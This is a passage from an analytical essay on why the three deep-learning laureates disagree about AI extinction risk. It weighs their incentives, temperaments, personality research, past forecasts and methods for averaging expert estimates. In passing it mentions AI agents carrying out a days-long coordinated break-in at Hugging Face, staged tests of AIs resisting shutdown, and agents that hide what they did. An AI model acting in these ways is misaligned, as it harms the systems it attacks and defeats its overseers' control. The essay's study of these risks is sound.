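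LeCun dismissed the danger before he began campaigning against LLMs. When he argued with Russell in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, nobody in the discussion relied on the limits of language models. LeCun's argument relied on people choosing the machine's objectives, as did his 2022 design. An older belief, that a machine will pursue the objectives its designers give it, could explain both his view of the risk and his choice of architecture.

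The laureates may disagree more about how much of an AI system should be learned from data than about LLMs. In 2021 all three contrasted hand-written rules of reasoning with networks that learn from data, the approach they had spent their careers on. But LeCun's design relies on a part that engineers write by hand to keep it safe, while Hinton and Bengio worry about the goals a network picks up in training.

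Sutskever's career is a partial test of this explanation, because he changed his mind about the method. He worked on safety at OpenAI while it was scaling up LLMs, and he still worries about safety now that he thinks LLMs will fall short. He has, however, changed his mind about how to release AI. He told Patel that he now puts more weight on introducing it gradually, because people can't imagine a powerful system until they see one. That is closer to LeCun's faith in learning by experience, but Sutskever is no less concerned about AI's power than he was before.

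All of this relies on when people stated their views publicly. Someone may have had doubts for years before publishing them, so the order of publication is only a rough guide to cause and effect.

### Who gains if they are right?

LeCun's company will look like a much better investment if LLMs are a dead end. Bengio's LawZero will seem more necessary if ordinary AI agents are dangerous, and even more so if a safe alternative is within reach, as he now says it is. Sutskever has raised $3 billion for a company that benefits if current methods fall short and safety matters. He also told Patel that he had ideas about how machines could learn better but couldn't discuss them freely, so outsiders can't check them.

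Sutton has a stake too. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning, and he thinks LLMs "might be at risk" if it succeeds. Javed told Sequoia Capital that everyone they hire "has to come to see what we see". This makes sense for a small laboratory with an unusual plan, but it also means that few people inside will tell the founders they are wrong. Javed thinks the large companies are too tied to their products to try a method that would make results worse before it made them better.

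These interests are a reason to check claims about which method will win, but they explain less about the laureates' views on extinction risk. LeCun could raise money for world models while admitting that they might be dangerous, as Sutskever does with his own plans. Bengio and LeCun also formed their views before they founded LawZero and AMI Labs, so their convictions may have led to their stakes in these organizations.

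Hinton isn't promoting a method of his own, and his change of mind went against his own analog project. A stake in a rival technology therefore doesn't explain why he makes his argument, whatever its flaws.

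## Does temperament explain the split?

Employer and research programme leave much of the split unexplained. Temperament probably has some influence on how people judge a danger that nobody can measure, so the split may partly reflect Hinton and Bengio being worriers by nature and LeCun being an optimist. But temperament can't be the main reason Hinton and Bengio became alarmed, because their opinions changed within months while their personalities presumably stayed the same. No study seems to have compared the personalities of AI researchers on the two sides, and studies of the public mostly find weak links between personality and such views.

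### Why Bengio ignored the danger for years

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio tried to explain why he had long neglected the danger and why colleagues he respects still dismiss it. He began by correcting the BBC, which had reported in a headline on 31 May that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had never said so. He had said that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their identity around doing something useful. He meant that he was reconsidering whether his research, which aimed to close the gap between AI and human intelligence, fitted his values.

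The word "lost" makes his warning sound like the result of a personal crisis. He was certainly upset, though. Later that August he told TIME that the situation "looks desperate for humanity" and compared his experience to learning that you have been building a bomb.

Bengio had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of AI. He followed the argument but hadn't taken in emotionally what it meant for his own career, and he carried on with his work, "somehow looking the other way". He also had ordinary reasons not to worry. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were far less capable than people. He assumed that human-level AI would work quite differently from current systems, which made it hard to design safety measures for it.

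When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed than critical. He had also spent over two years working on a method that might supply the deliberate reasoning language models lacked, so he had reason to think the remaining gap might close soon.

Bengio says he neglected the risk both because he misjudged how far away the danger was and because he avoided a painful thought. The timing favours the first explanation. If avoidance had mattered more, he should have resisted most when the danger seemed closest, but that is when he accepted it. Avoidance may still have delayed him, since he signed the pause letter about four years after he read Russell's book.

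Hinton has sounded calmer about his own part. When he left Google, he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. After winning the Nobel Prize in 2024, he distinguished guilt over something you knew was wrong from regret over something that may turn out badly. He said he felt only the second and would do the same again in the same circumstances. He also gave a practical reason for speaking out when he did, which was that he had left Google. None of this suggests that remorse drives him, although public remarks are weak evidence of what anyone feels.

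### Comforting arguments and "paranoia"

Bengio thinks that accepting the danger threatens a researcher's self-image. People want to believe that their work does good, so they dismiss frightening thoughts or find comfort in reassuring arguments. He also suggests that researchers could disagree without this bias. Two machine learning models can fit the same data equally well and still make very different predictions about cases unlike that data. Nobody has experience of machines more intelligent than people, so two careful scientists could extrapolate from the same facts to opposite conclusions.

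He says he may be biased too. His grandson was 20 months old at the time and constantly on his mind, and some days he wished he could stop thinking about the danger. Love for a grandchild is a good reason to face a threat, but it could also make the threat seem more likely than it is.

LeCun thinks the worried side has the psychological problem. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has put great effort into the risks of AI. He called the movement "super toxic" and said that its adherents in AI laboratories suffer from "paranoia", which leads them to make poor decisions, adding that "apparently people are having mental issues".

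Forlini mentions a *Financial Times* report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their fears that their work could cause serious harm. This is some evidence of distress, but it doesn't show that anxiety caused the belief, because anyone who believed their work could cause serious harm would probably be distressed, whether or not the belief was true.

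LeCun directed these remarks at effective altruists in the labs and at Dario Amodei, who denies being one. He didn't mention Hinton or Bengio, and the diagnosis would fit them poorly. By their own accounts, Hinton changed his mind while working on analog hardware, and Bengio after using ChatGPT.

LeCun told CBS News that he has faith in people, but he has said more about other people's pessimism than about his own optimism. "Pessimists just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate," he wrote in a post quoted in The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. That may be true of some people, but Bengio responded to his concerns about AI by founding a laboratory, and Hinton by lobbying senators. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that expecting the end of the world leads some people to want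 to prevent global crises and others to ignore them.

Bengio's and LeCun's diagnoses both explain why somebody might believe something false, without showing that it is false. An engineer can be paranoid and still find a real loophole, or complacent and still build a guardrail that works. Bengio is fairer, because he suspects himself too and objects both to certainty about doom and to ridiculing other people's views as science fiction. But his fairness doesn't make his theory about his colleagues any better supported.

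### What personality studies have measured

The closest thing to a test on AI researchers covers only one side of the split. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on questionnaires completed by about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend. On the "Big Five" personality traits, they scored higher than the general population in openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and, by the largest margin, neuroticism (the tendency to feel negative emotions). They did not score higher in agreeableness, the fifth trait. Fewer than 15% had a strong taste for risk.

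This fits the idea that anxious people worry about AI, but the survey had no comparison group of AI researchers who reject the danger, and they may be just as neurotic. Berg and colleagues also recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a popular topic, so the sample may not represent even alignment researchers very well.

Two other results from the survey don't fit the idea that gloomy people expect doom. The leaders of alignment organisations, who work on preventing a possible catastrophe, were unusually optimistic by temperament and tended to see themselves as "glass-half-full" people. When Berg and colleagues used the questionnaires to predict who supported pausing or drastically slowing AI, the best predictor was how much a person valued liberty, which is closer to politics than to anxiety.

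Studies of the public have larger samples but mostly measure whether people like AI. Guingrich and Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism* is the closest to the laureates' dispute. They surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023, and most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that more neurotic people and lonelier people had less favourable views of AI's large-scale effects, but doesn't say how strong the link was.

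Where researchers do give a figure for neuroticism, it is small or hard to interpret:

- In *GAAIS-J*, a Japanese study, the correlation between neuroticism and negative attitudes to generative AI was 0.14. Neuroticism therefore accounts for about 2% of the differences between people.
- Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, found no significant link among 298 Americans.
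- In *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, a study of 253 Chinese students, the correlation was −0.26, which would mean that anxious students were *less* negative about AI. But agreeable students scored higher on both positive and negative attitudes. One possible reason is that the negative scale ran backwards, with high scores meaning few negative attitudes. If so, the study agrees with the Japanese one.

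Stein and colleagues found that agreeable people liked AI more and that people inclined to believe in conspiracies liked it less. For someone one standard deviation more agreeable than another person, the model predicted an attitude about 0.2 points more favourable on a five-point scale. All eleven predictors together, including age and gender, explained 14% of the variation in attitudes. Applying such results to individuals would be rash. LeCun has the most favourable view of AI among the laureates but also uses the harshest language about his opponents, which doesn't fit the link between agreeableness and liking AI.

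Some researchers build a judgement about the danger into the trait they are measuring. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence*, a study of 543 people, defines "AI pessimism aversion" as an overly optimistic view that neglects AI's potential dangers. The psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* suggests that negative cognitive biases and a low tolerance of uncertainty may reinforce catastrophic fears about AI. LeCun's view would presumably count as a bias under the study's definition, and the review could make Hinton's look like a symptom. But whether a view is *overly* optimistic depends on how dangerous AI is, which no personality questionnaire can measure. The review also lists warnings from prominent experts among the sources of public fear, but those warnings can't explain why the experts themselves are worried.

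### A stable trait and a sudden change

Berg and colleagues point out that Big Five personality scores stay fairly consistent over a lifetime. Hinton was 75 and Bengio 59 when they became alarmed in 2023, and both had shown little sign of pessimism in the decades before. Hinton had assumed that networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing, and Bengio had felt good about his research. Bengio has since regained some of his optimism, as Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. A stable trait can't by itself explain why he became more fearful in 2023 and more hopeful three years later.

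Bengio also told TIME that he and Hinton had come to very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Because they changed their minds separately and within a few weeks of each other, the most likely cause is something that affected them both, probably the rapid progress of language models.

LeCun saw the same progress, however, and temperament might help explain why he reacted differently. Suppose one researcher starts with a 1% probability that AI will cause a catastrophe and another starts with 0.01%. Both then see evidence that is 20 times as likely if the danger is real. The first should now believe there is a 17% chance of catastrophe, and the second only 0.2%. The first may become alarmed while the second hardly changes their mind, although both reasoned correctly from the same evidence. A hopeful or anxious nature could have influenced where each of them started.

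But a person's initial view of the risk can also come from an argument. LeCun's low estimate in 2019 relied on his belief that engineers choose a machine's objectives. The fact that he hasn't changed his mind since doesn't prove he is stubborn, because if he was right in 2019, he had no reason to change it. All three laureates were stubborn enough to keep working on neural networks when most of their field considered the approach a dead end.

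LeCun's optimism is also selective. He worries much more about a few companies controlling AI than about AI escaping control, and a generally optimistic temperament doesn't explain that difference.

Hinton has already adjusted his 10–20% estimate to account for the people who disagree with him, whereas LeCun doesn't seem to have made a similar adjustment in public. This could reflect a difference in temperament, or LeCun may think the opposing arguments are bad.

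Temperament may affect who speaks more than what people believe. Bengio writes that it is difficult to accept having been wrong, both privately and "in the eyes of others". A scientist who finds this too difficult could become worried and say nothing, and the public would not know he had changed his mind.

### The same probability, a different decision

People can also agree on a probability and disagree about what to do. Bengio takes an example from Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. He was being careful about what to claim as a scientist, so he considered it conservative to play down the possibility. His colleague Leo Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen and take every precaution.

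Precaution doesn't always mean slowing down. Szilard also helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs and encouraged the American effort to build one.

Two people can give the same p(doom) and still disagree about whether to delay AI. Suppose both think there is a 2% chance of extinction from AI and that a one-year delay would reduce it to 1%. One thinks extinction would be 1,000 times as bad as losing a year of AI's benefits. For her, the delay is worth 0.01 × 1,000, or ten years of those benefits, and sacrifices only one, so she favors it. The other thinks extinction would be 50 times as bad. For him, the delay is worth only half a year of benefits, so he opposes it.

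There is better evidence that personality affects this kind of decision. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) reports on an automatic survey of 11 American adults a day, which had collected 8,551 responses by the end of May 2026. People rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and their support for further AI development on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of risk willingness was associated with 0.203 more points of support, so someone who answered 8 would typically be about one point more supportive than someone who answered 3. People who thought that most others can be trusted were also more supportive, by about 0.2 points.

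Jones asked what people wanted to happen, not how likely they thought a disaster was. A risk-taker might support AI because he thinks it is safe, or because he thinks it is dangerous and is willing to take the chance. The result could therefore help explain who signs a call for a pause, but it does little to explain why estimates of extinction risk differ.

The laureates' disagreement is too large for caution alone to explain. Hinton's 10% is at least 100,000 times the risk implied by LeCun's asteroid comparison. Still, caution may influence the numbers they give. Fear of complacency is a reason to give a higher number in public, and fear of panic is a reason to give a lower one, so their public estimates may be further apart than their private ones.

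### How a study could find out

A useful study would sample authors from the main AI conferences, so that it included sceptics as well as people who already work on safety. It would measure their personality, general optimism and willingness to take risks, and ask colleagues to rate them too, because people who are frightened about AI may describe themselves as more anxious than they usually are. The study would need about 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as the Japanese one at the usual 5% significance level.

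The researchers would then ask for a separate probability for each step from superhuman AI to extinction, and for estimates of unrelated dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Temperament would be a plausible cause if anxious people gave higher numbers for everything, but their beliefs about the technology would be a likelier one if they gave higher numbers only for AI. To separate people's caution from their estimates of the risk, the researchers would also ask them to assume a fixed risk of, say, 2% and say whether they would accept a year's delay to halve it.

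The same people would have to answer again every year, including after events like the Hugging Face break-in. The analysis would also need to allow for each person's research programme and familiarity with safety concepts, since Field found that people more familiar with these concepts tended to be more concerned. If personality scores from the first year predicted who later changed their estimates, and in which direction, that would be good evidence that temperament affects how researchers respond to news about AI. The test would be stronger if the researchers randomly assigned participants to see a new demonstration of either an AI resisting shutdown or a guardrail that worked, then checked whether anxious and optimistic people changed their estimates by different amounts.

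## How good are their forecasts, and how should an outsider weigh them?

An outsider who can't settle the matter from the laureates' jobs, methods or temperaments can still check their past forecasts. All three have made confident forecasts that failed. Hinton once expected too much of AI too soon, but most of their other failures were underestimates. This record is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that superintelligence is far away, but it is very little evidence about whether superintelligence would kill people.

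| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Wrong about the job, partly right about reading scans |
| Hinton, before 2023 | The danger is 30 to 50 years away | Around mid-century or later | Open, but he has abandoned it |
| Bengio, before ChatGPT | Abilities like ChatGPT's are decades away | None | Wrong |
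| Bengio, 2023 | Superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years (95% confident) | 2028 to 2043 | Open |
| LeCun, 2022 | A text-only model will never learn that an object moves with the table it stands on | None | Wrong |
| LeCun, 2025 | Just scaling up LLMs won't lead to human-level AI | None | Open |

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," he added, as quoted in The New Republic. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Bengio and Richard Sutton were on stage with Hinton and that nobody objected.

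Both deadlines have passed. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than in 2016 and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open radiology jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

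Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over the reading of scans, from his advice to stop training people. The prediction did somewhat better than the advice. AI now reads many scans, but most radiology models detect one condition in one type of image, such as lung nodules in a chest CT, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a day's work. The advice failed partly because diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, also pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading. And because AI made scans faster and cheaper, doctors ordered more of them. The Decoder reports that Hinton has since conceded that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected progress too soon, though he still thinks he had the direction right.

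Hinton predicted what would happen to a whole profession from what a machine could do, and most of his mistake was in the steps between the two. His extinction argument has a similar gap, because an AI could be more intelligent than people and still depend on them. The comparison is limited, though, because insurers and regulators could refuse to let software work alone, whereas an AI that had escaped human control wouldn't need their permission.

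The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such mistaken predictions. This partly supports Jensen Huang's complaint that frightening forecasts can harm young people even when they are wrong.

### Bengio's surprise and Hinton's shrinking timeline

Bengio made the opposite mistake. In his 2024 essay, he admits that before ChatGPT he and most other AI researchers "did not expect its level of capabilities to arise before decades". He was recalling his earlier view rather than quoting a published forecast, so nobody can check how sure he had been. He concluded that people should plan both for progress continuing at the same rate and for it stalling for decades.

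Bengio made a better guess in the same essay. He thought the missing breakthrough would combine GPT-4's knowledge and command of language with the planning ability of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Companies have since partly done this by using reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo also relied on, to train language models to reason before they answer. He gave no date, so he deserves credit only for predicting the kind of advance.

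The proper test of his forecasting will be his 2023 prediction, made with 95% confidence, that superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away. If it arrives in 2027, or still hasn't arrived by 2044, he will have been wrong despite being very sure.

Hinton told the BBC that he has shortened his timeline twice, from 30–50 years to 10–20 and then to ten or less, according to 凤凰网科技's summary of the interview, *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). The passing of time explains only a little of this, since a forecast of 10 to 20 years made in 2023 would have become 7 to 17 years by 2026.

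Repeated revisions in one direction can be a sign of bad forecasting. A good forecast already accounts for the news the forecaster expects, so someone who expects to say "five years" after the next round of news should say it now. But two revisions are too few to show that Hinton is making this mistake. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, both would go in the same direction half the time.

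### The moving table

LeCun's clearest failed forecast came in 2022 on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said everybody knows that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but that even "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is" would never learn this from text, because "that information is just not present in any text."

The first version of ChatGPT, released later that year, had learned only from text and could already answer questions like this. Chatbots now answer them easily, but the leading ones also learn from images, so they are a poor test of what a model can learn from text alone.

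LeCun was probably right that people rarely bother to write down such an obvious fact, but he wrongly assumed that a model can learn only what somebody has stated. A story in which a waiter stumbles with a tray of glasses makes sense only if the glasses move with the tray. A model that has to predict the next word in millions of such stories will do better if it learns that rule.

The example was part of his broader argument that text contains far too little information about the world to produce real intelligence, which may still be right. But he was certain about a limit, gave a plausible reason for it, and turned out to be wrong within about a year. An outsider should remember this when weighing his comparison of extinction to an asteroid strike, because an estimate of one in a million leaves almost no room for such mistakes.

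### Are LLMs a dead end?

In a 2025 talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun ruled out reaching human-level AI by "just scaling up LLMs". By the following spring he saw the approach as essentially a dead end, according to Brown University (2026).

These claims are hard to score because they have no deadline and because the word "just" is open to interpretation. The leading models now learn from images as well as text, practise by reinforcement learning and use other software as tools. If one of them reached human-level intelligence, LeCun could fairly say that scaling alone hadn't done it, while his critics could fairly say that he had dismissed the approach that worked.

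His 2023 view that LLMs were not good at mathematics has held up poorly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the results since then, including gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that Alpöge guided the work for months and that the proof runs to 250,000 pages. Marcus is right that the AI didn't do it alone, but it would have been little help if it were bad at mathematics.

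The agents in the Hugging Face break-in also showed skill with software, since they kept up a coordinated attack for several days. LeCun now makes an exception for programming and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences, 凤凰网 reports. He would deserve more credit if he had exempted mathematics before the results came in.

The evidence favours LeCun most on vision. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests whether models can infer what a picture implies but does not show directly. People passed 93.1% of the time, while the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 53.6% of the time, even at its maximum reasoning effort. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, describes another study, posted in October 2026, in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero report that a small model represented the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. The first test is more persuasive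 because other researchers ran it, whereas LeCun's study supports his own theory.

Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, provide more mixed evidence. They collected 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They then tested 18 models, and 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception. That is partly because 58% of the questions came with a picture, but the models still went wrong at least about twice as often on picture questions as on text questions. Extra reasoning also helped far less with vision than with text, as LeCun would expect.

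The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, while people working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right. The models also had to answer reworded versions, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives little reason to think that LLMs are blind.

The same test can be used to check LeCun's older argument that errors add up. Kelly and colleagues put the questions in groups of four similar ones and measured how often a model answered all four correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer would do this for 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the groups. The five best models averaged 85.8%. Their errors cluster in a few difficult groups, so they are more reliable on the rest than his formula predicts, though still far from perfect.

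### Why survival proves so little

A good record of forecasting what machines can do is a poor guide to extinction risk, which also depends on what goals the machines would have and how governments and companies would respond. Gans complains that scientists often go from things they know to calls for action they don't fully understand. He was writing about Hinton, but LeCun's trust in the world's institutions to keep AI safe also goes beyond the findings of computer science.

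Nobody can score the extinction forecasts themselves, because nobody would be left to do so if humanity died out, and survival would do little to show which forecast was better. Suppose an outsider thinks that a 10% risk over the next decade, the figure Hinton called reasonable, and a risk of practically zero are equally likely to be right. Humanity's survival to 2036 has a 90% chance on the first view and nearly 100% on the second. If humanity does survive, the outsider should lower the probability of the first view only from 50% to 0.9 / 1.9, or about 47%.

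The steps that would have to come before extinction are easier to check:

- **AI research:** Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Bengio's fast route to superintelligence depends on this step.
- **Robots:** In July 2026 LeCun said that machines couldn't yet do what a ten-year-old can do, "or even what a cat can do" (French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*). A robot that could tidy a kitchen it had never seen would be a surprise for him, and would bring AI closer to managing without people.
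- **Conflict:** Companies could report how often agents doing ordinary work hide what they did or resist being stopped. Tests that researchers have staged can't show how common this is.
- **Control:** Outside evaluators could check whether a fix that worked on one model still works on the next, more capable one.

Forecasters often score such questions by squaring the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a 60% chance that a robot will pass the kitchen test by the end of 2028 and another gives 5%. If it passes, the first scores 0.16 and the second 0.90. If it doesn't, the first scores 0.36 and the second 0.0025. The result on one question could be luck, but after fifty an outsider would have a fair idea of whose judgement to trust on these steps. None of the three laureates seems to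 have published a list of such forecasts.

### Should LeCun give Hinton more weight?

During the quarrel on X in autumn 2023, Hinton complained that LeCun could call the risk tiny only by giving almost no weight to the opinions of equally qualified experts. LeCun replied that their assumptions were wrong. In a post VentureBeat quotes from the same exchange, he rejected the idea that superhuman AI was "just around the corner".

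Philosophers have argued for years about what to do in this situation. They call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's well-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out in their heads each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45.

On the equal-weight view, which Adam Elga has defended, each friend should now consider the other just as likely to be right. Neither has any reason, apart from the disagreement itself, to think the other made a mistake. Hinton asked roughly this of LeCun, and did it himself when he lowered his own estimate.

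On the reasons-first view, people who disagree should believe what the evidence supports. If the bill really comes to $43 each, the friend who calculated correctly can stick to her answer, and the other should change his. Thomas Kelly has defended a view of this kind. It avoids the odd result that a correct calculation counts for half as much whenever somebody else makes a mistake. But it's hard to follow in practice, because the friend who got it wrong also thinks he calculated correctly. LeCun takes this view in his reply to Hinton, so his reply depends entirely on whether the assumptions really are wrong.

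Suppose the second friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill. Even most people who favour equal weight would agree that the first friend needn't meet him halfway, since an absurd answer shows that something has gone wrong. LeCun seems to regard the extinction warnings as similarly absurd. But many qualified people don't find them absurd, whereas anybody can see that a share can't be larger than the bill.

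Elga also noticed that in complicated disputes, people often don't regard their opponents as peers, because the two sides disagree about so many related questions. LeCun thinks Hinton is wrong about LLMs, about whether machines would seek control and about whether guardrails would hold. Each could therefore respect the other as a scientist and still not trust his judgement on this subject.

Outsiders have no answer of their own to defend, which makes giving the experts equal weight more attractive. Many people defer to famous experts anyway. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* mentions someone who had been unconvinced by the arguments about AI risk until Hinton spoke out in May 2023. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, advises readers to compare the arguments instead, and calls the lack of consensus a sign of an immature field.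 The website belongs to a book that predicts extinction, but the advice is sensible for readers with the time and knowledge to follow it. Other readers will have to combine the experts' opinions somehow.

### Two averages

Suppose, for illustration, that three experts put the risk of extinction at 15%, 20% and 0.01%. The first figure is the middle of Hinton's usual range, the second is a stand-in for Bengio's view, and the third errs on the high side for LeCun's.

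The simple average is (15 + 20 + 0.01) / 3, or about 12%.

The other common method averages odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 20% is odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of the three odds is the cube root of their product:

(0.1765 × 0.25 × 0.0001)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0164.

Odds of 0.0164 correspond to a probability of 0.0164 / 1.0164, or about 1.6%. The same three opinions therefore give two answers that differ by a factor of seven.

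The simple average is right if one of the experts has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be the one. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are roughly measuring the same thing and tend to be wrong by some multiple, such as ten times too high or too low. The laureates' disagreement looks more like the first case, because it depends on whether a few arguments hold. But the simple average then depends mostly on how many experts are on each side. It would be about 12% whether the third expert said 0.01% or one in a million, which seems unfair to an expert with good reasons for a very low number.

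The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because one very low answer can dominate it. If one expert answers exactly zero, the mean is zero whatever the others answer.

The choice of average also affects Hinton's complaint, because a very low final number doesn't prove that LeCun ignored anybody. If LeCun ended up at 0.01% after taking a simple weighted average of his own estimate and one of 15%, he gave the 15% a weight of at most 1 in 1,500. But if he started from one in a million and took a weighted geometric mean of the odds, he could have given the 15% a weight of 38% and still ended up at 0.01%.

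### Three famous men are not a sample

Both methods wrongly treat the three laureates as independent, equally informative sources. They received their prize for making neural networks work, and that knowledge is useful here, but it doesn't make them experts on forecasting or security. They are also in the news partly because they disagree.

The laureates' opinions aren't independent. Hinton and Bengio were probably reacting to the same progress in language models, so they might share a mistake. Hinton's usual estimate also allows for other people's doubts, while his own impression in 2024 was that the risk was more than 50%. Small decisions about how to combine the three men's estimates change the result a great deal.

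| Estimates used | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, 20% and 0.01% | 12% | 1.6% |
| The same, but with one in a million for LeCun | 12% | 0.35% |
| The same, but with 50% for Hinton | 23% | 2.8% |
| Hinton and Bengio as one opinion of 17.5%, LeCun at 0.01% | 8.8% | 0.46% |

The results range from about one in 300 to almost one in four, although every row uses the same evidence about AI. The calculations also treat the three men's forecasts as being about the same event over the same period, which their public statements don't support.

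A broad survey gives an outsider a better starting number than the laureates do. In one survey of 2,778 researchers, the median estimate was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. Those researchers may share mistakes too, but they weren't chosen for being famous or for disagreeing. The laureates are more useful for their arguments. An outsider can raise or lower the starting number depending on whether Bengio's argument about loopholes or LeCun's argument about guardrails seems more convincing, and revise it again when the next robot, escaped agent or failed fix provides evidence.
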